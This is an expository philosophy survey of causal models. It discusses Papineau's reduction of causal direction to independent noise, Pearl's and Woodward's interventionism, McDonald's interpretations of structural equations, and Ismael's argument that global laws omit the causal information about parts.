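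Some correlations in quantum mechanics appear to violate Reichenbach's principle. Physicists can prepare a pair of *entangled* particles, send them far apart and measure both. The results are correlated, and in 1964 John Bell showed that, if quantum mechanics is right, holding fixed the state of the particles' source couldn't remove all such correlations, whatever that state was like. Alain Aspect's experiments in the early 1980s agreed with quantum mechanics. One measurement doesn't seem to cause the other either, because a signal between them would have to travel faster than light.

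Papineau responds by adding a term to each law for how the chance event turned out. For the bomb, the term records whether the atoms decayed. He calls the resulting law *pseudodeterministic*, since it looks deterministic although nothing settles the extra term in advance. If the extra terms in different laws are independent, the derivation works as before. The terms for entangled particles aren't independent, so under the thesis the two results aren't causally related. Papineau suggests treating them as one joint effect of the source. Outside the laboratory, he argues, entangled particles soon interact with surroundings that nobody has arranged to reveal the entanglement, so researchers who study smoking or schools can ignore the problem.

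The verdict about the particles is reasonable and follows from the probabilities. But the extra terms make it harder to exclude contrived noise, because a term that only records how a chance event turned out isn't very different from N′, which recorded which houses we had picked. Papineau could reply that physics assigns chances to radioactive decay given what came before, but not to switches given which lamps are on. This reply again relies on a physical difference between earlier and later.

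### What Pearl could accept

Papineau complains that most people who use causal models take the models' direction for granted. He says his structures are exactly like causal models, except that in the usual ones "the asymmetries are normally assumed rather than explained". Defining counterfactuals or actual causation isn't much of an achievement if we can start from equations that already have a direction. Papineau is happy to use these definitions, such as those that make Suzy's throw a cause of the shattering, but he thinks the main task is to explain the equations.

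Pearl could accept the explanation as an addition to his framework. Structural equations would remain primitive in the formalism, and the rules for interventions and counterfactuals would stay the same. Papineau's theory would explain what makes an arrow in a diagram correct, which Pearl's division of the world into "in" and "out" did not. Pearl would only have to give up the claim in his preface that causal relationships are building blocks of physical reality.

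He can keep his argument that causal models go beyond the probabilities of the variables in them. In the model M of tutoring, motivation appears in two equations, so the noise terms are independent only if we treat motivation as a separate variable. The statistics of the other three variables don't settle this, and Papineau's theory relies on a wider set of facts.

Woodward resists even this much, holding that we can draw causal conclusions from probabilities only with the help of other causal information. He endorses Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out". Papineau answers with a theorem by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. If the correlations among some variables leave their causal order open, there are always possible correlations with further variables that would settle it. But the theorem depends on Reichenbach's principle and faithfulness, and the world may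 not contain the further variables. Woodward is probably right about how researchers reach causal conclusions, but that doesn't refute Papineau's thesis, which is about what causation is.

Papineau also reverses Woodward's order of explanation. Suppose that both school funding and parents' wealth affect exam results. Parents may choose an expensive school freely, but their choice is correlated with their wealth, so the results at expensive schools exaggerate the benefit of the funding. Assigning school places by lottery would remove the correlation. On Papineau's view, an intervention is just a way of producing a cause that makes it independent of the effect's other causes and leaves everything else as it was. Interventions are useful for finding causal relations that exist independently of them.

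Papineau's theory doesn't guarantee that such interventions are possible. A structure of laws can have independent noise while it is undisturbed, yet break down when somebody takes control of one variable. Papineau mentions that random assignment in a drug trial might make patients anxious, and that their anxiety could disable the mechanism by which the drug normally works. He says that the equation for the outcome will often survive a change to the equation for the treatment, but that nothing in the nature of causation ensures it. Pearl would therefore still have to assume autonomy separately. If the thesis can be repaired, he can use it to identify the equation for Y, but not to establish whether the other equations will still hold when he removes that one.

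## Neutral and methodological readings of causal models

Epidemiologists and economists use causal models without settling whether Papineau's theory can be repaired. Several philosophers think we can do the same, without choosing between reducing causation and treating causal laws as primitive. The switch and the light are a good test of this position. The equation "light = switch" is correct and "switch = light" is not, although they have the same solutions. Someone who declines to choose still has to say what makes only the first equation correct, or explain why the question needs no answer.

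### One formal model, several kinds of content

McDonald separates a formal model from its *interpretation*. By itself, the equation E = A only relates two symbols, each of which can be 0 or 1. An interpretation links each value to something that could happen. In a *particular* interpretation, A = 1 might mean that this switch is closed at noon, and E = 1 that this light is on. A *general* interpretation covers the switches and lights in many houses at once.

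Nearly everyone accepts three conditions on interpretations. A variable's values must exclude one another and together cover every possibility, so that the variable always has exactly one value. Different variables must also stand for distinct things. A model can't have one variable for the temperature in Celsius and another for the same temperature in Fahrenheit, because intervening on only one of them would represent something impossible.

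An interpreted model is accurate if it meets these conditions and the relations its equations represent hold. McDonald deliberately leaves open what those relations are, so a metaphysical account has to specify them.

| What equations represent | What "light = switch" means | What rules out "switch = light" |
|---|---|---|
| Causal influence, left unexplained | The switch influences the light | The light doesn't influence the switch |
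| Lawlike regularities | A regularity connects switch and light | Independent noise, as Papineau proposes, or a direction built into the regularity itself |
| Counterfactuals | The light would be on if the switch were closed, and off if it were open | A rule against backtracking from the light to the switch |

On the first reading, interventions needn't represent anything in the world, because the influence already has a direction. On the counterfactual reading, they matter because they restrict the ways in which we may imagine the light going off. Pearl is hard to place in this table because he takes the functions in his equations to represent laws, but describes the empirical content of those laws as a set of counterfactuals. McDonald thinks Pearl's position depends on how Pearl relates a law to its content.

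This neutrality is useful because philosophers who disagree about what equations mean can still work together on a definition that makes Suzy's throw a cause and Billy's not. If they succeed, actual causation reduces to whatever the equations represent. But using a neutral formalism doesn't avoid the choice between readings. The requirement that the relations "really hold" is the same for all three, so it doesn't explain what makes "switch = light" false. McDonald doesn't claim that it does. In her survey, she identifies what an intervention represents as a neglected question that is key partly because a reduction to counterfactuals depends on the answer.

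The formalism also isn't neutral about what is possible. McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, argues that a model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities. In the earlier example, a train reaches the station whichever track the points send it along. If there could have been a second train, both tracks could have been occupied at once, so we can give each track its own variable. We can then hold the left track empty, set the points to the left, and find that no train arrives, so the actual setting of the points, to the right, counts as a cause of the arrival. If there could only have been one train, the two tracks aren't distinct in the required sense and we can't give them separate variables. The setting of the points then isn't a cause, since the train arrives either way. We therefore have to decide how many trains there could have been before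 we can say whether the model is accurate.

### Interventionism as a method

In 2015 Woodward described interventionism as a set of methodological proposals and not an ontology. He offers it as a way to clarify and test causal claims, without trying to identify what in reality makes them true. According to Dong, in *The Ontology of Causation*, Woodward still accepts the kind of ontology that scientists need when they decide which entities and properties to treat as basic in their field, as geneticists do when they classify genes. He objects to the idea that methodologists must first settle metaphysical questions about what causation fundamentally is.

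This stance helps with the charge of circularity, because we can test one causal claim by relying on others we already accept. For example, flipping the switch changes the light, but unscrewing the bulb leaves the switch where it is. These tests give us strong reason to accept "light = switch" and reject its reversal.

But a test gives us evidence of a fact, and we can still ask what the fact is. Woodward's best answer is probably that the fact is just the difference between the two results: the light responds to interventions on the switch, and the switch doesn't respond to interventions on the light. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward, in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, call such claims "thin". "Aspirin relieves headaches" means that headaches respond to interventions on aspirin. It doesn't specify the chemical process responsible, so it can survive almost any discovery about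 the chemistry. They admit exceptions, such as the nineteenth-century physicists who experimented with cathode rays and couldn't have known to control for X-rays, which Röntgen discovered only in 1895. But they argue that such cases are rare, and that we can usually find the mistake in a bad experiment by examining the experiment itself.

This is a good reason to trust thin claims, and a scientist may want nothing more. However, a thin claim is still a causal claim, because an intervention on the switch has to cause the switch to move. If Woodward stops here, he leaves causation unexplained, much as Pearl does when he treats structural equations as primitive in his formalism. Woodward can reasonably say that his project doesn't require an explanation, but it doesn't follow that none exists.

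Dong goes further and argues that the metaphysician's question is misconceived. The argument relies on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between questions asked within a framework of concepts and questions about the framework as a whole. "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" is a question of the first kind, which evidence can answer. "Is causation a fundamental part of reality?" is of the second kind, and Dong holds that it makes sense only as a practical question about whether causal concepts help us predict, explain and control things. On this view, reductionists and realists both mistakenly treat it as a question about a reality independent of any framework. Dong points out that statisticians adopted causal models because the models helped remove bias from their studies, not because a metaphysician had convinced them that causation was real.

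On Dong's view, once we have variables for the switch and the light, which one affects the other is an objective question within the framework, not a matter of choice. Dong also accepts that a reductive framework might one day prove useful, and admits having no conclusive argument against metaphysicians. This leaves Papineau's project largely intact. His thesis gives the wrong direction for some equations with normally distributed noise, which is an objection whether we regard the thesis as a discovery about reality or as a proposal for a better framework.

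### The worldly infrastructure of causation

Even if interventionism is only a method, we can ask why the method works. Papineau asks what in the nature of causation makes causal inference possible, and answers with a theory of what causation is. Weinberger and colleagues ask a similar question but look for general features of our world that causal reasoning relies on, which they call its "worldly infrastructure". They compare causal reasoning to vision, where we judge an object's shape from its shading by assuming that light comes from above. We are usually right because the sun is overhead.

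They discuss five features, each a kind of independence. In the second stage of their project, they ask why these features exist but only sketch some answers.

| Feature | Example | Suggested basis |
|---|---|---|
| *Statistical independence*: many variables are uncorrelated | Coin tosses and share prices | Forces weaken with distance, and interactions with the surroundings wash out correlations |
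| *Possible interventions*: we can often change one thing without affecting others by a separate route | A randomized trial | Largely the same, since a local change has little effect far away |
| *Modularity*: some causal relations can change while others stay the same | Heating one of two coupled springs alters that spring only | Natural selection, in organisms |
| *Value-relation independence*: what sets a cause's value is separate from how the effect responds to it | Closing more switches doesn't make bulbs less reliable | None of its own |
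| *Realization independence*: large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on most small-scale detail | Engineers can model a bulldozer without a theory of quarks | Natural selection in organisms, and in physics the reasons why small-scale details cease to matter at larger scales |

The physical explanation of statistical independence is the most developed. The weak and strong nuclear forces matter only at distances smaller than an atom. Electromagnetism has a longer range, but ordinary objects are electrically neutral, so it rarely produces correlations between them. Gravity is weak, and the Earth's pull far exceeds that of any nearby object. As a result, most medium-sized things hardly affect one another unless they are in contact. Describing things coarsely also removes slight dependences. For example, the exact positions of the atoms in a coffee cup may depend very slightly on where its owner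 sits, but this dependence disappears if we measure the positions to only ten digits.

This could supply part of what Papineau's theory needs. When two planets orbit the same star, the star's gravity accounts for most of their motion, and we can treat small local disturbances as noise. If the planets are far enough apart, their noise terms are independent because the disturbances near one planet barely reach the other. Weinberger and colleagues say that Papineau doesn't suggest physical bases of this kind. That seems slightly unfair, since in 2022 he proposed quantum mechanics as a source of independent noise, but their explanation is much less speculative. However, it works best for things that are far apart. The influences on a person's weight and anxiety act within the same body, so distance can't keep them independent.

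Distance doesn't explain the direction of causation either. Forces weaken with distance in the same way forward and backward in time. The molecules in Gretta's frying pan obey the same force laws before and after she cracks the egg, but their motions are precisely coordinated only afterwards. The other explanation is that interactions destroy correlations. After two gas molecules collide, their momenta are correlated, and later collisions with other molecules soon destroy the correlation. But this happens because those later collisions are independent of each other, which is the kind of fact we wanted to explain.

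### Can the infrastructure tell cause from effect?

Value-relation independence is more helpful with direction. In the earlier example of 220 houses, half the switches are closed and one bulb in ten is dead. In one variation, people close more switches, so that 200 are closed. In another, the number of closed switches stays at 110, but half the bulbs fail.

| | Original houses | More switches closed | More bulbs dead |
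|---|---|---|---|
| Share of switches that are closed | 1/2 | 10/11 | 1/2 |
| Share of lamps that are on when the switch is closed | 9/10 | 9/10 | 1/2 |
| Share of lamps that are on | 9/20 | 9/11 | 1/4 |
| Share of switches that are closed when the lamp is off | 1/11 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Each change alters only one of the top two rows, which describe the houses from cause to effect, but alters both of the bottom two, which describe them from effect to cause. So we can recognize the correct direction by looking for the description whose parts can change separately.

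Some machine learning methods use a related idea to infer causal direction from a single dataset, given further assumptions, such as that the noise isn't normally distributed. In tests on pairs of variables whose causal direction was already known, such as altitude and temperature, these methods performed well above chance.

If a reductionist defines causal direction in this way, the result depends on which changes we consider. If new tenants leave more switches closed and also buy worse bulbs, both of the top two rows change. It is sensible to treat these as two changes and look at each by itself, but doing so relies on knowing that the tenants affected the switches and the bulbs separately. Weinberger and colleagues accept this, since they say the relevant changes are roughly those that interventions produce. They reason similarly about a gas in a rigid box in a large bath of water, where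 they say the temperature comes from outside the system because the gas doesn't influence the bath.

They therefore don't offer the five features as a definition of causation. They also deny that the features are "truth makers" for causal claims, or that causation must be accompanied by them in every possible world. They describe Papineau's aim as reducing causal relations to statistical independence, and they are sceptical of such a reduction. They claim only that our concept of causation developed in a world with these features and is useful because of them.

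This claim also limits where the concept applies. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward conclude in *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?* that a law linking X to Y is not enough for X to cause Y. General relativity may be an example. Its equations connect matter with the geometry of spacetime, but we need the geometry even to describe the matter. So it is unclear what it would mean to intervene on the matter and see how the geometry responds, and "matter causes spacetime to curve" may have no straightforward causal meaning. The three are equally reluctant to say whether there is causation in imaginary worlds that lack the infrastructure. Papineau says there is none in a world with only two colliding balls, but they would doubt that there is a definite answer under our concept.

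Weinberger and colleagues use a comparison with vision to distinguish explaining why causal reasoning works from saying what causation is. The position of the sun explains why shading is a good guide to shape, but being convex doesn't consist in having a bright upper half. Likewise, statistical independence may explain why we can discover that the switch affects the light without being what that effect consists in. Papineau needs the stronger claim that the effect does consist in such independence, so he has to defend it against cases in which the statistics don't match the causes. Weinberger and colleagues can accept such cases as failures of a generally reliable method. The drawback is that they get no further than Woodward in explaining the difference between "light = switch" and "switch = light", which remains a difference in what would happen under interventions.

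### What a law for the whole world leaves out

Pearl conceded that causality disappears if a model includes the entire universe. Ismael's *Causal Content and Global Laws* explains why, and argues that this does not make causal claims any less real. Suppose a law gives the state of a whole system at any time, and implies that two of its variables always vary together.

For example, a motor in a sealed machine turns at speed D. One wheel always turns at the same speed, B = D, and another turns twice as fast, A = 2D. A pump's output C is always six times the speed of the motor. Perhaps the fast wheel drives the pump (C = 3A), perhaps the slow wheel does (C = 6B), or perhaps the motor drives it directly (C = 6D). While the machine runs normally, all three hypotheses give the same output. They differ only if we separate variables that always go together:

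| What we set | Fast wheel drives the pump | Slow wheel drives the pump | Motor drives the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running: D = 1, B = 1, A = 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A = 4, with B = 1 and D = 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| B = 2, with A = 2 and D = 1 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| D = 2, with A = 2 and B = 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If the law for the whole system implies that B always equals D and A is always twice D, the lower three rows describe situations that the law forbids. So we can't tell from the law which hypothesis is correct. Ismael concludes that a causal model generally contains more information than the global law.

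The missing information is about the parts. We could predict a washing machine's final state from its initial state with a single equation. But to repair the machine, we need to know how each part would behave if we took it out and varied its input freely. In the assembled machine, the connections restrict each part's input, so an equation for the whole doesn't cover the inputs they rule out. Many arrangements of parts could produce the same overall behaviour.

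Ismael therefore reverses the usual order of explanation. Rules for separate mechanisms come first, and the law for the whole world follows from those rules and the way the world happens to combine the mechanisms. This also helps explain how we could know what would happen in situations that never arise, because we can isolate a pump in a laboratory and vary its input, but we can't experiment on entire universes.

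Ismael acknowledges an important limitation of this argument. Physicists use "law" both for a rule about how our universe develops and for a rule about which universes are possible. If the laws allow every arrangement of the basic parts, then the pump is connected only to the fast wheel in one possible universe and only to the slow wheel in another. We could then recover the rules for the parts from the laws in the second sense. Ismael replies that we believe in those possible universes only because we already understand the parts. This is a plausible account of how we learn about them, but it doesn't show that the rules for the parts are causal, since they might be symmetrical equations like Newton's. The argument refutes a reduction of causation to one law for how the whole world develops, but causation might still reduce to non-causal laws about the world's components.

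Ismael takes a position on whether causal claims describe something real. Ismael accepts Cartwright's argument that we need causal information to act, and adds that experiments on open systems can test that information. But the rules for mechanisms don't by themselves explain causal direction. To learn how a pump behaves, we vary its input, so we must already know which end is the input.

In *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation* (2023), Ismael traces the direction to the increase of entropy. Given that the universe began with low entropy, its present large-scale state screens off correlations with the past, so a change we make now should be correlated with later differences but not earlier ones. This asymmetry appears only when we describe the world on a large scale, which raises the worry that it is an artefact of our point of view. The worry seems less serious for structural equations,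 since switches and lights are large-scale things. The greater difficulty is getting from an asymmetry between past and future to one between the switch and the light. The temporal asymmetry rules out "switch = light" only if the switch's position comes before the light's response.

Price objects that Ismael hasn't explained why we can't affect the past, and thinks that the explanation must include the fact that agents are asymmetric in time. If he is right, the direction of causation depends partly on what agents are like. Woodward would find that hard to accept, because he denies that human agency has any special role in the notion of causation.
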